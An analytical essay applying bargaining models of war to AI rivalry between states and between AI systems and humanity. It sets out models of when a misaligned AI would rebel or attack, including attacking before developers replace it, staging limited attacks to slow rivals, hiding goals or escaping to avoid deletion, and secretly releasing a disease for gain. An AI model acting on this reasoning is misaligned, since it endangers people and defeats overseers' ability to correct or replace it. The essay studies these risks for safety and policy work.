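Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals who do expect such a shift. One difficulty they identify is that a country that would suffer badly for breaking a promise today may suffer little once AI has made it overwhelmingly powerful. Another is that its leaders may change, or want different things once domination is within reach. The penalty for breaking a public pledge would therefore have to exceed everything an aggressive government could gain by breaking it, and damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough. Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees",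 steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival.

They find reassurance more feasible if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or that the United States would get one and use it. The two-period model supports this by showing that partial reassurance can prevent a war even if the rival remains suspicious. Suppose the rival has p1 = 0.8 but sees only a one-in-three chance that p2 will fall to 0.3, and otherwise expects it to stay at 0.8. The expected p2 is then 0.63, and 2p1 − p2 falls from 1.3 to 0.97, just low enough for peace.

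A first-strike advantage creates a similar problem even when neither side is in long-term decline. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side suffers war damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.65 of the stakes, and B only if A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Cyber weapons may work like this, because an attack that relies on a secret software flaw fails once the target fixes it. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes a war by itself, but it narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems more dangerous. Powell traces preventive wars, first strikes and disputes over strategic territory to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

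The lecture notes *The Causes of War* list "costs of peace" as a separate reason for rational actors to fight. If each side must spend 0.15 on weapons to deter the other, but would lose only 0.1 in a war that ended the need for them, peace is more wasteful than war. An AI race could have this effect if neither side could safely stop buying chips and defences.

### What AI systems could do that states cannot

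AI systems may have ways to solve these problems that human leaders lack. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examine this in a three-post series, *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* The second post, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three causes of costly conflict between rational actors: private information, inability to commit, and miscoordination. Clifton et al. believe the list is complete except for a few implausible cases. They add conflict-prone preferences, such as spite, which make the other three more dangerous.

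Human leaders cannot open their minds to prove how much they fear war, but an AI system might come close by giving its rival a copy of itself to inspect. However, the copy might also reveal something the rival could exploit, as Japan would have done by explaining its war plan. Clifton and colleagues suggest conditional disclosure, in which a system reveals its strength and secret technology only if the rival has committed not to use that knowledge against it, and to settle the dispute by a lottery that reflects each side's true chance of winning. Alternatively, copies of both systems could inspect each other and report back only the facts needed for a deal. If AI systems can make commitments and disclose conditionally, there is always an equilibrium without costly conflict, in which neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour.

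Disclosure without such conditions can do harm. Suppose half of all defenders are strong and half are weak, and an attacker cannot tell them apart. It would gain 2 by attacking a weak defender and lose 4 by attacking a strong one, for an average loss of 1, so it attacks no one. If each defender then gets an AI system that can prove how strong the defender is, the strong ones will use it. The attacker will conclude that any defender who offers no proof is weak, which leaves the weak defenders open to attack.

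*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that in some games between an attacker and a defender, adding an informed AI leaves the defender worse off on average. An AI that committed in advance to stay silent would avoid the harm. Without that commitment, its silence isn't credible, because it has a reason to speak once it learns the facts.

Clifton and colleagues describe a possible solution to commitment problems called a "value handshake", in which two AI systems build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the two-period example, the successor would hand over the promised 0.6 in the second period because doing so would serve that goal. The rising side could not back out, as long as both sides had checked the successor and neither had kept enough power to overrule it.

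Clifton and colleagues give several reasons why AI systems might still fail to use these methods. Building a more transparent successor takes time, and a system that stops to do it could fall dangerously behind. Systems may also become able to start a destructive war before they can make such treaties, so the order in which these abilities arrive matters. Some systems may be too complex to verify. If the only way to learn how willing a rival is to fight is to simulate its decisions in many situations, the check may take too many resources.

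### Commitment races

Even perfectly transparent systems that can bind themselves may commit to demands that clash. Suppose two AI systems are dividing a prize worth 1, and each chooses in advance whether to be flexible or firm. If both are flexible, they get 0.5 each. If one is firm and the other flexible, the firm one gets 0.6 and the other 0.4. If both are firm, they fight and expect 0.3 each.

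A system that knows its rival will be firm should be flexible, since that gets it 0.4 and fighting gets it 0.3. But if it thinks the chance that its rival will be firm is below 50%, it does better by being firm itself. When both systems think this, both commit to being firm and they fight, even though neither had false information about the other's strength or broke a promise.

Each side does best by committing to a firm position before its rival does and making sure the rival knows. This creates a commitment race, in which each side hurries to bind itself before it has learned much about its rival or thought through the consequences. AI systems could run such a race very quickly. A state usually has some time to back down from an extreme demand, but an AI system that has rewritten itself to prevent backing down does not.

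A better ability to commit can therefore make conflict worse, because neither side can drop a firm demand when war approaches, as it could if the demand were partly a bluff. Clifton and colleagues add that a partial improvement in this ability could encourage threats. As an invented example, suppose nobody makes threats because nobody would believe them. Then a new technology makes threats credible, and the targets give in nine times out of ten. If actors now make a hundred threats a year, they will carry out ten. Rendall and colleagues expect that binding commitments through AI could help both cooperation and coercion.

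One remedy is for two systems to commit with an exception. They could agree to bargain again if their demands clash, and to move to a third round if they clash again. Another remedy is what the computer scientists Oesterheld and Conitzer call a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how delegates bargain that leaves every principal at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

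For example, the principals in the invented game could tell their AI systems to bargain as before, but to replace any war with a lottery that has the same odds and destroys nothing. Each principal then expects 0.5 instead of 0.3 when both systems are firm, and nothing changes in the other cases. The improvement is "safe" because the principals don't need to know how likely a clash is.

The instruction to bargain exactly as before is essential. If the systems treat a clash as harmless, being firm is always better, because it brings 0.5 instead of 0.4 against a firm rival and 0.6 instead of 0.5 against a flexible one. A principal whose rival used to give way would then get 0.5 instead of 0.6. Each principal must therefore be able to verify that the other's system still bargains as if a clash were harmful. Clifton and colleagues note that this version of the idea depends on strong abilities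 to commit and disclose.

A surrogate goal is a related safeguard against threats. Designers would make an AI system respond to a threat of something harmless, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as it responds to a threat against something its overseer values. If someone made the harmless threat and carried it out, it would do little damage.

### Preferences that make war attractive

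So far each side has cared only about its own gains. Suppose instead that each side has a spite level s, meaning that it counts every unit its rival loses as worth s units of gain to itself. The lowest share A will accept is then

p − (cA − s·cB)/(1 + s),

and the same change applies to B. With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, a spite level of 0.5 on both sides shrinks the bargaining range from 0.5–0.7 to about 0.57–0.63. At a level of 1, where each side values the other's loss as much as its own gain, the range closes altogether.

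Clifton and colleagues think such extreme spite is unlikely. Milder spite is still dangerous because it narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for misjudging the other side. A taste for risk has a similar effect, and so does unforgivingness, where a system would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than its preferred settlement.

AI systems might acquire spiteful preferences by accident. If developers select the systems that score best relative to their opponents, a system can do well by giving up one point to make an opponent lose three. Clifton and colleagues therefore propose finding and removing training environments that reward this. They also warn that a system trained on human choices could learn people's biases in conflicts, including biases those people would reject on reflection. Unlike the problem of private information, spite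 does not go away with greater intelligence, which makes a spiteful system better at hurting its rival.

### From war with humans to war between AI systems

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2026) applies the same model to war between people and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with ours. It leaves out vastly stronger systems because they would have little reason to bargain. In Goldstein's version, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, so A's share in a peaceful deal must lie between p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper misstates the upper limit.) Goldstein concludes that the usual reasons for peace may be missing.

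Humans and an AI system could easily disagree about who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI system's test scores into a chance of victory, no past AI–human wars exist for comparison, and biological weapons may do nothing to a machine. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty alone does not produce disagreement, since both sides might be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. He expects disagreement because AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, and because people may assume that machines will always be obedient. Suppose humans were certain they would win, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10% of what was in dispute. Humans would then offer the AI system at most 10%, and it would accept only if it put its own chance of winning at 20% or less.

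Goldstein also expects a commitment problem, because AI systems will keep gaining power through more data and computing power, sudden new abilities and self-improvement. Some compromises would also shift power, either towards an AI system if people let it improve itself or towards people if it accepts an off-switch. He proposes remedies such as measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow.

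His third concern is that a war, once started, would be hard to limit. He models this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they keep the war limited and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one wages total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Restraint is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Human armies have often kept wars limited by using focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own to be spared in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities.

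*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the same kind of game to model the decision whether to fight. In one equilibrium, humans and the AI system leave each other alone. In another, each attacks because it expects the other to. Fearon thought two states could easily escape such a trap by talking, since both prefer the peaceful outcome. His argument is less reassuring here, because an AI system that planned to attack would also say it was peaceful.

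Some of these arguments apply better than others to a conflict between two AI systems. The systems may be less likely to disagree about the odds, because similar systems can analyse evidence in similar ways and might be able to inspect each other's copies. But they would still have no past wars to learn from.

Shifts in power carry over more directly to conflict between AI systems, although it is harder to predict which side will gain. Between AI systems and people, the AI systems are usually the side gaining power. Two AI systems may both improve quickly, and if they improve at the same rate, neither one's chance of winning changes. The dangerous case is when one system expects the other to make a sudden gain that it cannot match.

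Limits on fighting might be easier to agree on, since both sides would have data centres, copies and power supplies to protect. Two AI systems could spare each other's data centres to avoid retaliation, as armies have sometimes spared each other's cities. This reciprocity would not protect people, because neither system would have a population of its own to lose. Unless the systems or their principals cared about human lives, a war that the systems considered limited could still kill large numbers of people.

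## Adjusting for the speed of AI development

Slow AI development can either lower or raise the chance of violence. It gives rivals time to negotiate, check each other's promises and repair weak defences, and no actor can expect to win within days. But it also keeps several near-equal actors in existence for longer, which gives each of them more time to decide that a rival is about to overtake it.

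Both effects change the total risk over the whole period of rivalry. In an invented example, a fast takeoff leaves rivals competing for six months at a risk of 10% a year, which gives a total risk of about 5%. A slow takeoff leaves them competing for ten years at 2% a year, which gives a total of about 18%, even though the yearly risk is a fifth as high. The slow takeoff would have the lower total only if its yearly risk were below about 0.5%.

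The example counts only violence between rivals. A single winner could still kill people who resisted it, so someone who fears that more than war may prefer the slow takeoff despite the 18%.

### Able to attack before able to agree

AI systems could more easily avoid war if they could inspect copies of each other or build successors designed to keep treaties, but Clifton points out that these abilities may come too late. Early in a slow takeoff, systems might be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design a complete successor, examine a rival's inner workings or understand their own reasoning well enough to foresee a conflict. Until then, they may be little better than humans at proving their strength or keeping their word.

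Current models suggest that the ability to attack is arriving before the ability to prove how a model will behave. An open-weight model can already turn security fixes into working attacks, but no developer can reliably prove to a rival what its model would do in a crisis.

The speed of the takeoff determines how long this gap lasts. If the ability to attack arrives 40% of the way through the takeoff and the ability to make binding treaties arrives 60% of the way through, the gap lasts two years in a ten-year takeoff and two days in a ten-day one. But two years is long enough for governments to negotiate on the systems' behalf and for researchers to work on the missing abilities.

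When progress is slow, an actor also loses less ground by stopping to build a more transparent system. If capability doubles every year, a rival that keeps working is only about 6% ahead after a month. If it doubles every week, the rival is about 20 times as capable by then, and few actors would accept falling that far behind for the sake of transparency.

### Rebelling before a replacement arrives

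The gap is more dangerous if some systems have strong reason to act before it closes. This could happen in a simple model of misaligned AI systems, where each system aims to take over the world for a goal that no other system shares. They are all therefore enemies of humanity and of one another. A system that waits grows stronger, but more rivals appear in the meantime.

Let P be the chance that a system defeats humanity if it attacks now, and N the number of AI systems that would then fight over the result, each with an equal chance of winning. The system's overall chance of success is P/N. If P starts at 1% and grows by a factor a every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by a factor b, the overall chance after t years is

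0.01 × (a/b)^t,

until P reaches 100%.

With a = 2 and b = 1.5, the system does best to wait about six and a half years before attacking. By then P has reached 100% and the overall chance is nearly 7%, and waiting longer would only add rivals. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so the best time to attack is the first day, when the chance is 1%. The first day would still be best if the starting chance were one in 100,000.

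The systems that improve most slowly therefore rebel earliest, usually without success. If developers train the next version of a system towards a slightly different goal, the current version is also under pressure to act before they switch it off.

A system in this position might try to slow its rivals instead. Suppose it stages a limited attack in year three that frightens people into restricting AI, so that N grows by only 20% a year. Even if this halves its own chance of beating humanity, its overall chance eventually rises to about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking for control on the first day. If the restrictions come only in year six, its overall chance reaches at most about 0.4%, which is worse than attacking for control on the first day.

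If the model is right, a slow takeoff would produce a series of failed attacks, some of them deadly, long before any system had a good chance of taking over. The probability of at least one death should then be much higher than the probability of human extinction. Repeated attempts could still make a takeover likely, since a hundred independent attempts with a 1% chance each would have a 63% chance of at least one success. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because each failure would give people a reason to tighten security.

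The ratio of a to b determines when a system attacks, but it attacks at such low odds because the model assumes that peace is worth nothing to it. If its successor would still achieve a tenth of what the system wants, accepting replacement is better than any attack with less than a 10% chance of success. The model also leaves out any penalty for a failed attack and assumes that no two systems can settle their differences by dividing what they want.

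It allows for temporary alliances but predicts that they will break down. Suppose two allied systems each get 50 if both wait and 20 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 51 and the other gets 10. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. But if a surprise attack were worth 49 instead of 51, neither would want to attack an ally that it expected to wait. The other systems may also unite against whichever one is closest to victory, and even help humans to stop it.

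### A leader and a laggard

A second model, the one that compares attack time with lag plus defence time, allows AI systems to defend themselves. It also covers an attack by the later system, the laggard, on the earlier one, the leader. Each system needs the same takeoff time before it can prepare an attack or a defence. For the laggard's attack, the steps are:

- The laggard can attack at lag + takeoff time + attack time.
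- The leader's defence is ready at takeoff time + defence time.
- The laggard therefore succeeds if lag + attack time < defence time.

If the laggard is four months behind and its attack takes two months, it can beat a defence that takes seven months but not one that takes five.

This model assumes that both systems take off over the same length of time, so takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels. It therefore has no direct effect on who survives. If the laggard can copy the leader's methods and grow faster, the effective lag shrinks.

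Slower progress can also lengthen rivals' lag behind the leader. An eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index equals about seven months of progress at the recent pace, but would equal more than two years at a quarter of that pace. If preparing an attack takes no longer than before, the leader has more time to use its advantage. But rivals also have more time to copy the leader, and a slower takeoff is usually expected to leave more of them competitive.

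Being able to win is not yet a reason to attack. Let W be the value to the leader of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and N the value of not attacking. The leader attacks if its chance of success is greater than

(N − F)/(W − F).

Suppose the leader values a successful attack (W) at 1 and not attacking (N) at 0.5. If failure brings only trade sanctions, the value of a failed attack (F) might be 0.45, and the leader attacks if its chance of success is above about 9%. If failure means the leader's own destruction, F is 0 and the threshold rises to 50%. The conclusion that a leader would nearly always attack therefore depends on the assumption that failure would do it little harm.

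The model also assumes that an attack permanently decides the outcome, that a completed defence works against every later attack, and that the systems do not bargain. Under these assumptions, additional rivals make an attack less attractive. A system with an 80% chance of defeating each rival has only a 33% chance of defeating all of them if there are five. A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, since the real leader may already threaten it.

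In the first model, additional rivals had the opposite effect and made systems attack sooner. The results differ because a system can make itself safe only in the second model. The danger of a longer period with many rivals therefore depends heavily on how good defences are.

In cyber conflict, whether attackers have the advantage may depend on how much defenders have invested in security. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and the attacker knows one of them. A defender that has found and fixed ten at random still has a 90% chance of being vulnerable, but that falls to 1% if it has fixed 99. A slow takeoff gives defenders time to get from ten fixes to 99, provided they use that time to find and fix flaws.

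### When the rivals are states

An important difference between states and the AI systems in both models is that a failed attack on a nuclear power could destroy the attacker. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict* considers two states, a hegemon and a challenger, that care mainly about their relative power and have AI that does what they want. If the hegemon is first in a fast takeoff, the challenger is too weak to stop it, and war becomes less likely. If the challenger is about to be first, the hegemon may want to strike but has to fear nuclear retaliation.

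In a slow takeoff, a small lead gives neither state much reason to attack. The Metasophist also cites the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who proposed in 1958 that arms races in quality lead to war less often than arms races in quantity. In a race for quality, a breakthrough can change who is ahead at any time, so a lead is less likely to be permanent. AI progress may be a race of this kind, but the competition for chips and data centres is also a race in quantity.

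The Metasophist worries mainly about secrecy in a slow takeoff. If neither side can detect the other's AI inside its own networks, neither can enforce an agreement. The result might be a long campaign of small, deniable acts of sabotage. Most of these would be conflict in the broad sense, though some could kill people.

A reader's reply to the essay challenges the assumption that AI does what its owner wants. Systems may obey only while their operators run them at limited power, and a race gives operators a reason to raise the power despite warning signs. In that case, a race between states could end in a conflict with the AI systems.

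Experts on international security also disagree about speed. In the volume from Perry World House, the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states don't know what their rivals have or intend. She thinks a faster and more open race could be more stable because it would give everyone similar expectations. In the same volume, Miles Brundage says speed itself is the problem, since it rewards companies and countries that neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival will soon be able to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

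Kreps's remedy works only if the race is open as well as fast. In a fast race, rivals who keep their results secret would have less time to decide and no better information. Brundage gives reasons to expect such secrecy from competitors under pressure.

Another hopeful argument is that rough equality between AI rivals could reduce the danger. African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* puts the gap between American and Chinese AI at seven months, treats this as near parity and considers parity a likely prerequisite for governing AI. It compares AI to nuclear weapons, which were used only while one state had them. The Cold War suggests that restraint did not require full parity, because the United States still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It also suggests that reaching parity can be dangerous.

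*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways an AGI race could lead to a preventive attack. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that an attack is relatively more likely when a state that already has AGI wants to keep its monopoly than when a state wants to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly. This is plausible, since the state with AGI would know what its rival stood to gain and might have better weapons to stop it.

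According to RAND's analysis, as quoted in the AI newsletter Import AI, the likelihood of a preventive attack depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well the available preventive strategies would work, their downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. A slow takeoff weakens the expectation of rapid change, but it also gives sceptical leaders years to adopt the other three beliefs.

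*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, also count against racing. The United States has a reason to race if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and if states act rationally to survive. But on those assumptions, the country that is losing has a strong reason to use force before the race is over. To be consistent, a government that cites the military advantage as a reason to race must also take it into account when estimating the risk of war.

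### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using this motive to keep the peace, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. No state would try to dominate the others through AI, because it would expect them to sabotage its project. They could use covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres.

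MAIM's threat of sabotage works only if rivals notice the project in time. Suppose a state has a 10% chance each month of discovering a rival's secret project. The chance of discovery is 92% if the project takes two years, but 27% if it takes three months. MAIM therefore works much better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one.

A longer takeoff gives states more time to watch each other, but also more opportunities to make a mistake. If there is a 1% chance each month that a state misreads harmless work and attacks, the risk is about 3% over three months and 21% over two years. The 1% figure is invented, but a longer takeoff raises the total risk whatever the monthly rate is.

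AI projects may also be hard to recognise. In the Perry World House volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work identically, so verifying a limit would mean intruding on a country's military and economic secrets. Satellite photographs of a large data centre can't show whether its computers are serving customers or training a superintelligence. Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI visibly different from civilian AI.

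A second criticism concerns escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, rivals could only threaten to bomb them, which would be dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also objects to great powers enforcing limits on AI by threatening each other, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

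MAIM also assumes that governments would see the stakes in the same way. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, breaks the argument into premises, the first being that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. The paper also notes that treating a country as a single decision-maker is fairly accurate for China but less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key choices. It expects the US government to take more control if China begins to sabotage American projects. Before then, though, a company could cross a line that its own government had not noticed.

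If MAIM needs five conditions to hold, and each independently has a 70% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 17%. MAIM can fail without causing war, so the chance of war isn't simply the other 83%. For example, China would have little reason to attack if it didn't expect to be disempowered. The dangerous failures are those in which a state expects to be disempowered, but its rival doesn't believe the state will act to prevent this.

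*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to the critics and still defends deterrence. Much of the disagreement is about what the alternative to MAIM would be. MAIM looks reckless compared with a working treaty, but less so compared with an unrestrained race in which states would have the same reasons to attack and no shared understanding of what would provoke an attack.

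One alternative to MAIM is to make AI projects harder to destroy, but the two approaches conflict directly. In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller divides the ways to avert a preventive attack into protection, threats of retaliation, and rewards for restraint. Retaliation is difficult when nobody can prove who carried out a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore emphasises resilience and the ability to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons. A rival gains little from an attack that delays a project by a week instead of a year. But MAIM's threat works only if the project stays vulnerable, so a government has to decide whether it considers an attack on its own AI projects or a rival that nobody can stop the greater danger.

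### What states have done about nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are the closest precedent for a technology that rivals might attack before it is finished. These are the best-known physical attacks on them:

| Year | Attacker | Target | Active war already under way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Norwegian commandos, then US bombers | Heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway | Yes |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Yes |
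| 1981 | Israel | Iraq's Osirak reactor | No |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Iran's Bushehr reactors | Yes |
| 1991 | US-led coalition | Iraqi nuclear sites | Yes |
| 2007 | Israel | Syrian reactor | No |
| 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iranian nuclear sites | No |

Only the attacks of 1981, 2007 and 2025 happened outside an existing war, and Israel began all three. Neither Iraq nor Syria went to war in response. Iran fought back in June 2025, and twelve days of air and missile attacks killed hundreds of people in Iran and more than two dozen in Israel. Three cases are too few to estimate how often preventive strikes escalate, but they show that such a strike can either stay limited or start a war.

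Governments have also considered such attacks and decided against them. The Metasophist reports that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, but American leaders thought it would do too much harm. The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994. All three potential targets later built nuclear weapons. A count of completed attacks therefore understates how often states had a motive to attack, because it leaves out the cases in which leaders judged the likely harm too great.

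The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied attacks on nuclear programs, and serious plans for such attacks, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. All three conditions would hold if the United States considered attacking China, which it fought in Korea.

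China's ability to retaliate protects it. None of the countries in the table whose programmes came under attack had nuclear weapons at the time. If that pattern holds for AI, the United States and China are far less likely to bomb data centres on each other's territory than the table alone suggests. Data centres that their companies build in countries without nuclear weapons would be more exposed.

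Covert sabotage has been easier to keep below the level of war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It delayed the programme without ending it, and Iran did not go to war in response. This is the best precedent for the milder steps in MAIM, but the sabotage did not stop Israel and the United States from thinking it necessary to bomb Iran fifteen years later.

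An AI project is harder to stop by attacking it than a nuclear reactor is. Developers can copy a trained model to another site, and researchers who know a better training method can use it again elsewhere. Destroying a data centre would reduce the owner's computing power and delay its work, but the attacker could not be sure of having destroyed the AI system. To be confident of that, the attacker would have to hit many sites at once, or the people who run them, and the target would find it hard to tell such an attack from the start of a general war.

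Armies also have ordinary reasons to attack data centres, which handle communications, banking and military planning, so an attack during an existing war is weak evidence that states will start wars to stop AI. A forecaster needs to know whether the attacker was trying to prevent a future shift in power or to win the war it was already fighting.

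## Judging whether law and trade would keep competing AIs at peace

States attack a rival's reactors or data centres when they expect to lose more by waiting than by fighting. Companies within one country also overtake each other, sometimes within a few years, but they almost never attack each other's factories. They sue, merge or go bankrupt, because courts and police make violence a poor way to compete. Legal enforcement might also keep competing AI systems at peace, even if their goals differ from one another's and from ours.

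The AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks law and trade would probably keep competing AIs at peace. If he is right, the models in which AI systems attack early or rebel overstate the danger, because those models leave out courts, contracts and trade.

### Why AI systems might prefer law

Barnett argues that wealth among people, strength among countries and revenue among companies are all very unequal, but that a single person, country or company rarely holds more than 80% of the total. If power among AI systems follows the same pattern, no single system will be able to defeat all the others.

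AI systems could still take over by working together, but Barnett doubts they would unite against people. Developers train different systems separately and then adapt copies of each to different jobs. Even identical copies might each care about their own survival or property. He also expects AI systems to gradually get better at coordinating, so people would notice a growing alliance before it became overwhelming.

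The conclusion depends heavily on what the AIs are compared to. Among species, one holds nearly all the power. Power stays divided among companies partly because governments break up monopolies, so comparing AIs to companies already assumes that some of the law works.

The next step in the argument is that war is wasteful and risky, as in Fearon's bargaining model. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it steals, people may shut it down, and it will make no more paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can earn money and buy paperclips openly. But if it has no legal rights, its owner can alter or delete it at any time, which gives it a reason to hide its goals or escape.

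AI systems with different goals would also need protection from each other. Shared rules on property and contracts would provide it, and the easiest rules to adopt would be those already in use when the systems arrived. Humans could then keep their shares, land and pensions even when nobody needed their work. Barnett compares humans in that position to people over 80, whose savings the rest of society could easily take but doesn't, partly because everyone else would worry about being next. AI systems will also become obsolete as newer ones appear, so they too would have reason to protect the property of those who can no longer compete.

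Barnett accepts that this would not work for every goal an AI might have. A system that valued theft for its own sake would steal no matter what the law offered it, though he expects few systems to be like that. He also wants to keep some technical controls on AI alongside legal rights, and he still puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at perhaps 10%.

Robin Hanson made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need the country to respect their property much more than they need the locals to share their values. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law with humans that they used to keep the peace among themselves.

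Hanson's condition that one law covers everyone is important because robots that weaken a shared law put themselves in danger. Robots with separate rules for themselves and for humans can drop the rules for humans without weakening their own.

### Testing the argument

#### When the prize is enormous

An AI system that could spread through the solar system might care little about damage on Earth. If it expected to use the sun's energy for a billion years, a war that delayed its plans by 50 years would take away only 0.000005% of that time. The bargaining range, meaning the set of deals both sides prefer to war, would almost disappear, so even a small disagreement about the odds of winning could prevent a deal.

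But the risk of defeat does not shrink as the prize grows. A system with a 90% chance of winning would still lose everything one time in ten. The share it would accept instead of fighting depends on its goals. If twice the resources are always worth twice as much to it, it will demand about 90% of the prize. If the value rises only with the square root of the amount, it will settle for 81%, because √0.81 = 0.9. Systems whose goals are easier to satisfy will therefore accept a wider range of peaceful settlements.

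Barnett adds that a powerful system would have little reason to attack weak humans, just as a billionaire has no need to rob a minimum-wage worker to stay rich. The usual reply is that humans could still pose a serious threat by building another AI system with different goals. Limiting who may train new systems could remove this motive for attack without a war, but people would give up a lot of power by accepting the limit.

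#### When the strong take what they want

Law protects property only if those with the weapons respect it. Barnett's comparison with people over 80 explains why they might, but it works best if nobody can tell whose property would be taken next. When a society can clearly identify a minority, it can take that minority's property without frightening everyone else.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. The seizures damaged the country's trade, as Barnett's argument predicts, but the Inquisition carried them out anyway. AI systems would be able to tell humans apart from themselves even more easily than the Inquisition could identify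 merchants of Jewish descent.

Governments might also take property from AI systems. If AI systems came to own 95% of all capital within a few years but had no vote, governments would be tempted to tax most of it away. The systems could see this coming and act first. Salib and Goldstein are less worried, because most governments do not impose ruinous taxes on foreigners and foreign companies, who have property rights but often cannot vote. However, those groups rarely own most of a country's capital.

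#### When an advantage will not last

A misaligned system that is ahead of humans may expect to lose its lead, either because people use other AI systems to make progress on alignment or because developers replace it. This creates the commitment problem again, with very little time to solve it. Peaceful deals that transfer a lot of power take time to arrange, and negotiating would give up the advantage of surprise.

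Barnett responds that the objection treats misaligned systems as one side and humans with their aligned systems as the other. He expects many competing groups of humans and AI systems, with no clear division between them. He still finds this objection stronger than the other arguments for a violent takeover, and he recommends institutions that can adapt quickly enough to give newly powerful actors a fair deal. One such adaptation would let a system leave money to its own projects when its developer replaces it. The system would then have something to lose by attacking, even if it expected to be replaced within a year.

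#### The colonial precedent

Spain's rivalry with other European powers did not stop it from conquering the Aztec and Inca empires. Critics fear that AI systems could likewise take humans' resources while still competing with each other.

Barnett answers that these wars were between separate societies with different legal systems and little shared history, whereas AI systems would develop inside our legal system and depend on it from the start. He also doubts that colonising Africa was very profitable for Europeans, and thinks trade serves them better today.

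The point about separate legal systems is the stronger of the two, but a shared legal order has not always prevented violence. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But nobody with enough power was willing to enforce the law, and in 1838 soldiers expelled the Cherokee, thousands of whom died.

Who profited from colonisation also matters more than whether the whole country did, because settlers, soldiers and trading companies could gain from a conquest that left their country poorer. Similarly, an AI system might start a war that was bad for AI systems in general if it expected to gain from it.

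#### When a peaceful bargain is extortion

A reader's reply to *Consider granting AIs freedom* gives the example of an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly releasing a disease that killed its human business partners, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, it would profit on average, because its expected wealth would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its current wealth.

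According to Fearon's model, both sides would do better if people paid the system not to attack. But that would be extortion, and the same system or another one could demand a larger payment soon after. If the attack depends on secrecy, the system may be unable to threaten it, and then no bargain can prevent it. The reader adds that human societies depend on most people wanting to fit in and rarely looking for ways to cheat, and that future AI systems may not share these traits.

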